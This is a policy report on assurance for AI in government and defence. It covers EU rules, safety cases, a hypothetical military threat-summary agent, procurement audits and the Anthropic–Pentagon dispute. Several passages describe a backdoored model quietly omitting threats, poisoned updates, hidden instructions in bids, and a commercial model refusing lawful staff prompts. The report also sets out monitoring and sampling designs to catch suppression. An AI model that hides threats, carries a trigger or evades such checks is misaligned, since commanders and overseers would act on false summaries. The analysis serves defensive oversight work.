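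The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a ministry also uses such a system for civilian work, such as policing or benefits, the act applies to that use. The act also places duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe. Developers of the most capable models must carry out adversarial tests, assess severe risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code explains how to comply and includes loss of human control among those risks. Developers who follow it must consider whether a model tends to deceive or is misaligned with human intentions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

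The clearest request for evidence on misalignment is in a civilian code addressed to suppliers. A defence ministry that buys the same commercial model may benefit from the supplier's work under the code, but the supplier reports to the EU's AI Office, so the ministry would itself have to ask for the evidence. Tests done under the code would not cover a version that the supplier had altered exclusively for military use.

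### What two voluntary frameworks add

*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024), from the Alan Turing Institute, proposes a "system card" for agencies that buy AI instead of building it. The supplier and the buyer use this structured document to record evidence about a system's data, performance, security, legal basis and ethical risks. Reviewers then judge whether the evidence supports the proposed use.

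The card makes gaps visible. For example, if the supplier of a translation model leaves the entry on training data blank because the data is confidential, an official has to accept the gap, demand an answer or limit the model to less sensitive documents. Under an ordinary specification, the model could pass every test without anyone recording that the question had gone unanswered. The method still depends on the supplier's honesty and on reviewers who can recognise a weak answer.

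*AI Assurance* (2024), from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, describes a process that starts from how a system is used. Teams discover the risks of a particular system in its setting, assess and manage them, and repeat the work as the system changes. A written assurance plan records what the team will test and how it will deal with the results. For an agent that drafts procurement reports, the plan might cover hidden instructions in bids, false figures and whether staff catch them. The same model would need a different plan if it summarised intercepted messages.

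The two approaches complement each other because the card supplies evidence about the product and the plan adds evidence about the workflow. Both will miss a hidden loyalty if nobody thinks to list it. They also don't specify how a reviewer should reach a decision when a test result is good but the entry on training data is blank.

The table shows how far each of the main instruments covers each link of the chain. "Yes" means the instrument deals with the link directly, and "part" means it covers only some aspects or leaves them to the user's judgement. The last column shows whether the instrument calls for evidence specifically on manipulation or misalignment, rather than on general safety or performance.

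| Instrument | Status | Data and supplier | Model | Integration and inputs | Review and action | Updates and withdrawal | Evidence on hidden faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 act, sections 1512 and 1513 | Law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Manipulation |
| 2026 act, section 1533 | Law; assessments due by 2028 | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Neither by name |
| House draft on incident reporting | Proposal | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | Both, once someone notices a fault |
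| House draft on rapid deployment | Proposal | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Part | Manipulation |
| M-25-21 | Binding on US agencies, except for national security systems | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Neither by name |
| JSP 936 | Binding within UK defence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manipulation, as part of security |
| UK testing framework | Guidance | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Depends on the tests chosen |
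| UK risk toolkit | Guidance | Part | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Depends on the risks listed |
| EU duties on the most capable models | Law, with a voluntary code | Yes | Yes | No | No | Part | Both, mainly through the code |
| Turing Institute system card | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Manipulation, as part of security |
| MITRE assurance process | Voluntary | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the risks listed |

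## How would an assurance case for a whole workflow be built?

An assurance case is a structured argument that supports an official's decision about whether to use a system, even when the evidence about it is mixed. It links a claim about the system to the supporting evidence and records why the claim might be false. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems now need a safety case before they can be approved.

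### The parts of a case

Suppose a benefits agency says that its caseworkers catch at least half of the errors in an AI agent's drafts. That statement is the *claim*, and it is either true or false. The *context* is the claim's limits, such as which office it covers and how long each caseworker has. The *evidence* might be a trial in which caseworkers caught 60 of 100 planted errors. The *argument* is that the trial supports the claim because the planted errors resembled real ones and the caseworkers worked at their normal pace.

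British nuclear operators must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) tells inspectors to expect a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. The operator should also state what the case covers, how long it stays valid and what its weaknesses are.

A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim might be false. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is wrong, such as a month of appeals showing that caseworkers had missed most errors. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim could still be true. For example, if the caseworkers knew when the trial would take place, they may have read more carefully than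 usual.

Bloomfield and Rushby made the search for defeaters central to their method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), in which a finished case lists the defeaters its writers have answered. Engineers had no standard way to look for defeaters, so Gohar and Hunter (2025) sorted real examples into seven categories in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim was that monitoring would detect every novel attack within a day, and the evidence for it had a defeater. The people who build such a case can show that the defeater is wrong, reduce the problem, or record a residual doubt that someone must accept before the system goes into use. The method doesn't set a limit on doubt, so they have to propose one that suits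 the system and its risks.

### What changes when the system is AI

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies to find out how people build safety cases for AI. A traditional case for an aircraft or a reactor starts from a precise specification and a list of known hazards, and it stays largely valid until the design changes. These assumptions fit AI poorly, as do those of an ordinary acceptance test, and many AI tasks also have no agreed right answer.

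Lee and colleagues sort the claims in AI safety cases into three types. The first type asserts that a system is acceptably safe, or no worse than what it replaces. Constrained claims hold only within stated limits, such as using only text from internal sources. Capability-based claims hold because the system cannot or will not do the harmful thing.

That last type covers two different situations. An agent may be unable to delete files because its account lacks permission, or it may refuse to delete them because of its training. An engineer can check the permission in minutes, but a claim about refusal needs evidence of how the model behaves in every situation it might encounter. An assurance case is therefore stronger if it relies on controls outside the model wherever possible.

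The taxonomy also covers arguments, such as comparison with a baseline or comparing estimated risk with a threshold, and seven families of evidence, from tests and field records to mathematical proof. The categories overlap, and most real cases would combine several. Lee and colleagues found that comparisons in the studies they reviewed often lacked a stated limit or a checked baseline. At most a tenth of the studies connected claims to monitoring in service.

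### The tender-evaluation example

Lee and colleagues tried their method on a government pilot. Two officials normally score each contract bid separately and then resolve any differences in their scores. The pilot replaced one of them with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The model received the bid and the scoring rules but had no training on past decisions, because such training could have made it agree with officials simply by copying them.

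Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the claim was that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. Pairs of reviewers scored 200 synthetic tenders. Pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time, and pairs of a human and the model were inconsistent 2.8 per cent of the time, both below the 5 per cent limit set in advance. Lee and colleagues concluded that a government could safely adopt the new process, with continued monitoring.

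The example is useful because it states the claim, the baseline and the limit, so a reader can see where the evidence falls short. If inconsistency means the share of tenders on which a pair disagreed, the gap between 3.0 and 2.8 per cent is less than half a tender. With six disagreements in 200, the true rate could also be as high as 5.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which is above the limit. Counting individual scores instead of tenders would provide more data, though scores for the same tender are not independent.

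Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong. Two reviewers who both favour long, polished bids can choose the same wrong supplier. In live use, the model is meant to assist the remaining official with assessments and justifications. An official who reads these before scoring may simply follow them, which would raise agreement without improving the decisions.

The claim is also much wider than the evidence. Lee and colleagues define the risk to include security, privacy, compliance and several other qualities, but they report figures only for consistency. Their trial did not include a bidder who hides an instruction to the model in white text. The evidence could support the narrower claim that, on synthetic tenders with no hostile bidders, GPT-4o agreed with an official about as often as a second official did.

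### A case for a daily threat summary

Powell and Oswald, who proposed the system card, recommended in 2024 that government develop example cases, including one for language models in intelligence analysis. The case below and its numbers are hypothetical.

A military command receives about 400 written field reports a day from its own units. An agent reads them overnight, drafts a threat summary for the commander's morning meeting and files requests for more drone surveillance. An analyst reviews the draft, and a collection manager, the officer who allocates surveillance aircraft, decides on each request.

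The command's top claim is:

*For 30 days, while version A of the model summarises English-language reports from the command's own units, at most 1 in 100 serious threats in those reports will be missing from the commander's summary or wrong in it. No aircraft will move at the agent's request unless the collection manager approves.*

A threat counts as serious if two experienced analysts independently say the commander must know about it that day. The claim is about whether the summary is faithful to the reports, not whether the reports are true, since a false report could deceive a human analyst too. It also doesn't cover intercepted messages, other languages or the use of the summary to choose targets.

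The table breaks the claim down by link in the chain. Each person who signs for a link has read its evidence and defeater and accepts responsibility for that link. The commander signs the top claim last.

| Link | Evidence needed | Strongest defeater | Who signs | What reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and supplier | The supplier's signed record of the data and of how it made version A | The record is accurate, but the data contained poison that nobody noticed | Contract officer | The supplier reports a breach or changes its data sources |
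| Model | At most 6 errors on 600 serious threats from past reports; an audit for hidden flaws | The model has a trigger that no test contained | Head of testing | A new version, or a flaw in a related model |
| Integration | Failed attempts to make the agent exceed its permissions | An administrator can rewrite its instructions after the test | Network security officer | Any change to instructions, tools or permissions |
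| Inputs | Trials with instructions hidden in copies of real reports | An enemy with a captured terminal can keep trying until one works | Counter-intelligence officer | A lost terminal, or a new source or language |
| Output and review | Analysts catch at least 59 of 100 errors planted in drafts | The agent's own errors are harder to notice than planted ones | Senior analyst | New staff, less time or a falling catch rate |
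| Action | Tests showing that the software blocks any flight without approval | The collection manager approves everything, so approval means little | Chief of operations | More than 95 per cent of requests win approval |
| Updates | A contract that requires notice, and a daily check on fixed test cases | The supplier makes a change too small for the check to notice | System owner | Scores on the fixed cases shift |
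| Withdrawal | A timed exercise in which staff write the summary without the agent | Staff managed on a quiet day but could not during a battle | Chief of staff | Six months pass, or experienced analysts leave |

The limit of 1 in 100 assumes that the agent gets at most 2 per cent of serious threats wrong and that the analysts catch at least half of those errors, so that errors on at most 1 per cent of serious threats reach the commander. The command can be 95 per cent confident that the agent's error rate is below 2 per cent if the agent makes no more than six errors in 600. It can be equally confident that the analysts' catch rate is above half if they catch at least 59 errors in 100. If both results are achieved, the command can be at least 90 per cent confident that both limits hold.

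These tests are hard to pass. An agent with a true error rate of 1 per cent, half the permitted rate, would still fail the 600-threat test about four times in ten. One with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would pass 97 per cent of the time. The analysts may have more trouble than the agent, because the expert reviewers in the studies described earlier missed more than half of the errors. To pass, the analysts would probably have to note the main threats themselves before opening the draft.

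The defeater for the review link could also make the calculation wrong. If analysts catch half of the planted errors but only a quarter of the agent's own, 1.5 per cent of serious threats will be missing or wrong, and the top claim is false. The command can reduce this doubt by planting errors that earlier versions of the agent made instead of invented ones.

Other defeaters are easier to address. The command can require two people to approve any change to the agent's instructions and cap surveillance requests at ten a day so that a compromised agent cannot flood the queue.

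### The claim that today's evidence cannot support

The 1 in 100 limit depends on the model having no hidden disposition to leave out or play down particular threats. A backdoor might make it omit any report that mentions a certain bridge. If none of the 600 past threats mentions the bridge, the agent could pass the test perfectly and later omit a report that the enemy is crossing it.

No audit available today could rule this out in a frontier model, so the command cannot show that the defeater is wrong. The head of testing should not label the risk "low" and sign either, because no measurement supports that rating. The command can refuse the deployment or change it so that less depends on the assumption.

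Suppose units already mark about 30 of the 400 reports as urgent. In a narrower deployment, an analyst reads those 30 in full and writes the top section of the summary before opening the agent's draft. The agent summarises the other 370. It can suggest surveillance, but its account can no longer open a request, so an officer must open it.

The command can now defend a different top claim, that a person reads every report a unit marks urgent and passes it to the commander, and that the agent cannot request an aircraft. This claim holds whatever the model's aims are, because it depends on who reads the reports and what the agent's account can do. The command keeps the 1 in 100 limit only as an estimate of ordinary error in the agent's section.

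The agent could still suppress reports of threats that no unit recognised as urgent. The analyst could also read a random 40 of the 370 routine reports each day and compare them with the draft. If the agent were suppressing five reports a day, the sample would include at least one of them on 44 per cent of days, and almost certainly within a week. A backdoor that activated only once, on the morning of an attack, would be more likely to escape detection. The commander has to accept that remaining doubt in writing, and should not assume an area is quiet because the agent's section doesn't mention it.

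At four minutes a report, the analyst would spend 4 hours 40 minutes reading 70 reports, compared with almost 27 hours for all 400. The command would still save most of the time it hoped to. In a battle, units might mark 200 reports urgent, and reading them would take more than 13 hours. The case should state how many urgent reports the analysts can handle, and it should be reopened if units exceed that number.

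### When the supplier replaces the model after 30 days

Version B arrives on day 30. The command doesn't have to start again, because much of the case never depended on version A.

| Part of the case | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a serious threat, past cases and list of defeaters | Keep, and add new ones | They describe the work, not the model |
| Human reading of urgent reports | Keep | The model has no part in it |
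| Limits on the agent's account | Keep after a quick check | Software outside the model enforces them |
| Exercise in working without the agent | Keep until the next one is due | It tests staff |
| Supplier's record | Replace | It covers only version A |
| Tests for errors and hidden instructions | Repeat in full | Version B may fail in new ways |
| Audit for hidden flaws | Repeat, or record that it is missing | A clean result does not carry over |
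| Analysts' catch rate | Repeat with version B's drafts | A more fluent draft may hide errors better |

For updates, Lee and colleagues suggest arguing that the new version shows "no statistically significant degradation" from the previous one. This is a weak standard when the test is small. If version A made four errors on the 600 threats and version B made ten, the error rate would have more than doubled, but the difference would not be statistically significant. Version B would be rejected under the fixed limit of six errors.

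Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass. A version with a true error rate of exactly 2 per cent has just under a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the supplier sent 12 such versions in a year, the chance of at least one passing would be about 40 per cent. Adding new cases every month makes the test stronger and prevents staff from adjusting the agent's instructions until the agent does well on 600 familiar examples.

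If the repeat tests take ten working days, version A has to stay in service for another two weeks. If the supplier has already withdrawn version A, the case lapses on day 30, and the analysts write the whole summary themselves until version B passes.

Once version B is running, the command needs to know how it normally behaves. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026), a proposal for British departments, treats the start of live service as a separate stage, in which staff record typical inputs and results, set alert levels and hand over to a named team. If version A suggested four surveillance flights a day and version B suggests nine, that record would show the change. The proposal is sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether it improves results.

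### Paper safety and the Nimrod crash

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that escaped during air-to-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had been finished the year before the crash, and that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

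Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work and left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including the fatal fire hazard. BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The Ministry of Defence's project team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, acting as independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

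In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety". Military safety cases were too long, and consultants wrote them with little help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. The consultants argued that a system was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. A command that has already announced its new AI agent could easily produce the same kind of document.

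Length is still a problem in other industries. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* says that offshore safety cases run to 400 to 800 pages and that few of the workers they protect are likely to read one. Yu and colleagues warn that reviewers of very large cases may check the presentation instead of the argument.

There is also little evidence that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues, who support their use, found almost no research comparing them with alternatives such as detailed technical standards. They take seriously the criticism that writing a case encourages people to look for evidence that confirms it. Detailed standards are also a problem for AI, because nobody can yet list all the ways a frontier model might fail. This is a reason to try assurance cases, but it doesn't show that they will make AI safer.

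Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted the armed services to write short "Risk Cases" themselves, with a major role for front-line staff. Powell and Oswald prefer that the supplier and customer write an AI case together, since the supplier holds much of the evidence. Both aims can be met if the supplier provides evidence and the command writes the argument. The analysts who read field reports every day would be good at suggesting defeaters.

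The safeguards usually proposed to stop an assurance case from becoming a paperwork exercise are independent challenge, recorded defeaters and the power to refuse sign-off. Each safeguard has to change what people can do. The Nimrod safety case already had an independent adviser and a list of open hazards, but neither helped, because the adviser did not read the reports and nobody refused to sign while the fatal hazard was open.

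For the threat summary, the challenger would come from outside both the command and the supplier, and would try to prove the claim false. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends counterclaims and counter-cases to reduce confirmation bias. A counter-case here might argue that the agent will miss an attack, and cite as evidence a doctored report that got past the analysts. AI can help look for flaws in the case, though in 2025 Yu and colleagues found that models were useful reviewers but tended to make things up and give vague advice. Current models should do better, but the command should not use version B to review its own assurance case.

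Nobody should be able to sign while a defeater remains open, or change its label from "open" to "tolerable" without new evidence. Britain responded to the Nimrod Review by creating a separate regulator for military aviation, one of the government's main changes listed in UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The threat summary's challenger would likewise need authority to keep the agent switched off. If a commander could override the challenger in an emergency, the override should include the commander's name, the unanswered defeater and an expiry date.

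## Who can check the supplier, and who can check the government?

The assurance case for the threat summary needed evidence from the supplier and a challenger with the authority to keep the agent switched off. Government buyers often have neither, because suppliers keep much of the evidence to themselves and most of the people who could challenge a deployment work for the government that wants it.

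### What the buyer and the supplier can each see

An office that rents a frontier model can see what it sends, what comes back and whatever its own software records. It usually can't see the training data, the refusals the developer trained into the model, or the faults other customers have reported.

The supplier can't see everything either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes these limits for Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers. Once Anthropic hands a model to the Pentagon or a defence contractor, it can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A built-in monitor scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. An update requires installing a completely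 new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers first test with prompts that imitate real work.

This arrangement protects secrets and stops the supplier from interfering during an operation. But it also means nobody sees the whole chain. If Claude Gov began leaving paragraphs out of intelligence summaries, Anthropic would not notice. The Pentagon might notice, but it could not look for the cause in the training records unless Anthropic shared them.

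Five contract terms would help:

| Term | What the supplier would agree to | What the buyer could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | Plain-text prompting and private retraining through an API, or the model file itself | Run audits that a chat portal doesn't allow |
| Notice of updates | Warning before any change, with the old version kept available | Repeat its tests before switching, and go back if the new version fails |
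| Records of training | Signed records of the data and saved copies, and a list of what the model is trained to refuse | Check that the delivered file is the one the developer made, and tell a planned refusal from a fault |
| Incident disclosure | Prompt reports of serious faults found anywhere | Search its own logs for the same fault |
| Right to stop | Suspension at any time without penalty, and return of the buyer's data | Act on a bad test result |

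Suppliers and buyers have to disclose incidents to each other, because a supplier that cannot see classified prompts learns of faults in classified use only if the buyer reports them. Suppliers reasonably object to handing over the model file, since a spy could steal any extra copy. Retraining through an API avoids creating that copy, and an auditor could also inspect the file on the supplier's premises.

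### What agencies obtained in 13 purchases

Agencies have often failed to secure much simpler terms. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) covers 13 purchases by the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. It draws on 44 contracts and agreements signed between 2018 and early 2025. The sample doesn't represent all federal purchases, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

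The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities write disaster plans. It used an existing contract to meet its deadlines, but then found that it could not require the supplier to test the product after the award. FEMA also bought a system that assesses storm damage from aerial images, but it hadn't secured the data rights it needed to share the results with state and federal partners. Staff noticed that the system had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling but didn't document the problem, and the agency extended its use of the supplier for another year.

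Maven's early contracts had no clear requirements because the Pentagon wanted the technology quickly. Officials later found they could not hold suppliers to account, and began adding performance requirements. GSA acquired one chatbot without asking for it, because the supplier had added it to maintenance software. An office that doesn't know it is buying AI is unlikely to negotiate terms for it.

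Some buyers did better. Maven officials gave several suppliers small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger contracts. GSA tests the performance of the models on its USAi platform over time, and its contract limits suppliers' access to users' conversations.

None of the four agencies systematically collected such lessons, and officials told GAO they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI. In June 2022 the Pentagon called for a toolkit with standard clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights, but it was still unfinished in September 2025. All four agencies have now agreed to collect lessons, so future buyers should at least not have to discover the same gaps themselves.

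### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known dispute over AI contract terms was about how the buyer could use the model. Until 2026 the Pentagon had few complaints about Anthropic. It had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

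In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. The Pentagon argued that the government decides which lawful operations to carry out, and that a supplier's restrictions amounted to a veto.

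On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, who had been negotiating for the Pentagon, said in an email to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

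Michael had also written the memo that justified the designation. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". After Anthropic gave evidence that it had no access to deployed models, the Pentagon argued instead that the company might poison a future version.

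Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The law in that case concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no reason to expect covert sabotage from a company that had argued openly about its terms. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require the risk assessment to come from its intelligence under secretary. In this case it came from the official negotiating the contract.

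The appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports the majority's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised tasks. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the danger of a heavily restricted model shutting down during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, had made a similar case against Lin's decision, arguing that a military faces operational uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

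The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

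The Pentagon's fear of a poisoned update is reasonable for AI in general. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model and had not explained why those tests would miss hidden biases. The sleeper agents experiment shows why they might. But a backdoor could just as easily go unnoticed in Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok, which the Pentagon was adding to its networks at the time. If poisoned updates were the main concern, the obvious response would be to demand training records and deeper access from every supplier, because excluding one company doesn't reduce the risk from the others.

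### What "any lawful use" does to safeguards

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 requires an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The clause lets the department use a product for anything the law permits, regardless of the supplier's usual terms.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has three kinds of protection: its training, filters that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and a usage policy that customers accept. An "any lawful use" clause overrides only the policy, so a model that has learned to refuse certain requests will go on refusing them, even when they are lawful. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, where the commercial version of Claude refused some staff prompts. Anthropic worked with the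 agency and its contractors to fix the problem, and nobody suggested that the company had acted maliciously.

A buyer with such a clause could treat every refusal of a lawful request as a defect and ask for a version of the model without that refusal. That version would need a full set of new tests, because training a model in one setting can change its behaviour in others, as Anthropic found in its experiments on cheating. Removing a refusal to plan strikes, for example, might also make the model less reluctant to get round an access control.

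A model may also be unreliable for a lawful use. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly for this reason. Under the clause, a supplier can still warn against such a use but can't prohibit it, so the Pentagon's testers have to find out for themselves whether the model is fit for it. They have no manual that covers generative AI.

The government told the court that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" whatever the contract said. No clause can rule that out, but it would be easier to investigate if the supplier listed the refusals it had trained into the model. Testers could then confirm each one and treat any other refusal as a fault or a breach. The list wouldn't reveal a refusal that appears only in a rare situation.

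### Who could do the checking?

No existing body has all four things a useful checker needs: access to the model and to the way an office uses it, the skill to test both, independence from the supplier and the user, and the power to refuse approval.

| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Depends largely on cooperation from developers and agencies | Specialists in testing frontier models | Part of the US Commerce Department | None over another agency's purchase |
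| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Has tested frontier models with safeguards off | Strong published record on cyber ability and misbehaviour | Outside the US government, but part of the British one | None |
| Military testers | The system as deployed, including on classified networks | Strong on weapons; methods for generative AI are immature | Work for the department that wants the system | Can report a failure, but other officials decide |
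| Private assessors | Whatever the supplier or buyer grants | Varies widely | Depends on who pays and who can edit the report | Can decline to give an opinion |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records and staff | Audit and investigation more than model testing | Protected by law, but the President can dismiss them | Can only recommend |
| Congress and GAO | Agency records and testimony, with limits on intelligence | Strong on contracts and programmes | Outside the executive | Congress can withhold money or change the law; GAO can only recommend |

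The strongest technical evidence in the table comes from AISI, which has also published an account of serious incidents in its own tests. But military testers can see how a Pentagon office has set up its agents, and AISI can't. The Pentagon also already has to approve each new model before use. An obvious improvement would be to have specialists from CAISI or a private assessor work alongside military testers, and to bar anyone from approving a model while a serious finding is unanswered.

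Private assessors could add capacity quickly, but an assessor that depends on a supplier for access and future work has a reason to be lenient. METR's terms for Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, let Anthropic edit the draft summary. A government could reduce this dependence by choosing and paying the assessor itself and publishing what access the assessor had, though the assessor would then depend on the government.

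GAO is the most independent American body on the list, but it is slow. Its study of AI purchases took 18 months, and agencies had retired three of the 13 systems by the time GAO published it. A review that long would not fit within the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models. GAO could examine whether the approval process works, but it would need a different kind of team to test each model before approval.

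### Who would look for loyalty to the government itself?

Independence from the supplier is not enough if the hidden loyalty is to someone in government. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the executive branch has every reason to look for a model's hidden loyalty to a foreign state or to the model's developer, but no such reason to look for a loyalty to itself. It also has plenty of influence over the companies that could create such a loyalty, because it awards their contracts, licenses exports of the chips they depend on, authorises their products for government use and enforces competition law.

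In their commentary, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman expect companies to bias their models without any official asking, if the companies think this will win faster approval. This might begin with the neutrality rule in M-26-04, because the administration that buys the models also judges what counts as neutral.

As evidence of political pressure, FAI cites the Biden White House's efforts to get social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. Lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them without deciding that question. The Anthropic dispute is a closer example, because the government used its buying power against an AI developer that refused its terms. (FAI supported Anthropic in the appeals court.) But that demand was public and concerned permitted uses, and there is no evidence that any official has asked a company for a secret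 loyalty.

FAI also overstates its case when it says that every institution in a position to evaluate frontier models is inside the executive branch, since METR and AISI are not. Its claim that nobody independent checks for loyalty to the executive is better supported, because the published work of METR and AISI mostly concerns other risks.

The executive also contains people with different interests. A president would want to know if a model secretly favoured a cabinet member, and a new administration would have a strong motive to search the models it inherited. Career officials and inspectors general may also object. These checks are weaker than they look. A new administration may take office after the damage is done, and President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, in January 2025.

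FAI wants Congress to create an evaluator, inside GAO or in a new body, with legal authority to test the models the government uses and a duty to report to Congress. Dillingham and colleagues also suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until 1995. Until Congress acts, they want independent researchers to test commercial models, which congressional offices also use.

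Part of this work would be fairly easy, because there are few likely beneficiaries. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 400 files about possible misconduct by members of the current administration, then the same 400 files with the names changed to members of the previous one. If the model recommends an investigation in 70 per cent of the files about current officials and 80 per cent of those about former officials, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 1,000 tries. The evaluator would still have to find out whether someone caused the gap deliberately or it came from the mix of news stories in the training data.

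A loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances would be much harder to find. Today's methods do not justify a promise that an audit would detect any planted loyalty, though FAI hopes companies will welcome audits because they could then make that promise to an official.

Secrecy is the larger obstacle. Tests of commercial models reveal little about Claude Gov or a model the Pentagon has customised with its own data. The law allows the Secretary of Defense to stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing matters such as intelligence and sensitive operational plans, although the inspector general must then tell Congress. GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not over activities the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

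Testing the supplier's model would also miss any bias an official had written into an agent's standing instructions. Any new body would therefore need staff with security clearances and a legal right to see the instructions, permissions and logs of agents in use, including those on classified networks. It could report the details to the congressional intelligence committees and publish how many systems it examined, how many failed and how often an agency refused it access.

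## Why has governance lagged behind adoption?

Governance has lagged partly because the Pentagon's leaders chose speed, telling officials in January 2026 to waive checks that held AI back. But the lag began earlier, and scarce skills, divided authority and immature test methods also contributed. Most of the public evidence is American, because GAO has examined the Pentagon's arrangements in unusual detail.

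### What GAO found in October 2026

Responsible AI is the Pentagon's name for its effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. A May 2021 memo set six broad aims, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. The Responsible AI Division, a small team inside the CDAO, supports the rest of the department with this work.

In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for the division, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled only three, Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while they restructured the office. In April 2026 CDAO's own records still listed 29 of the 64 tasks as unfinished.

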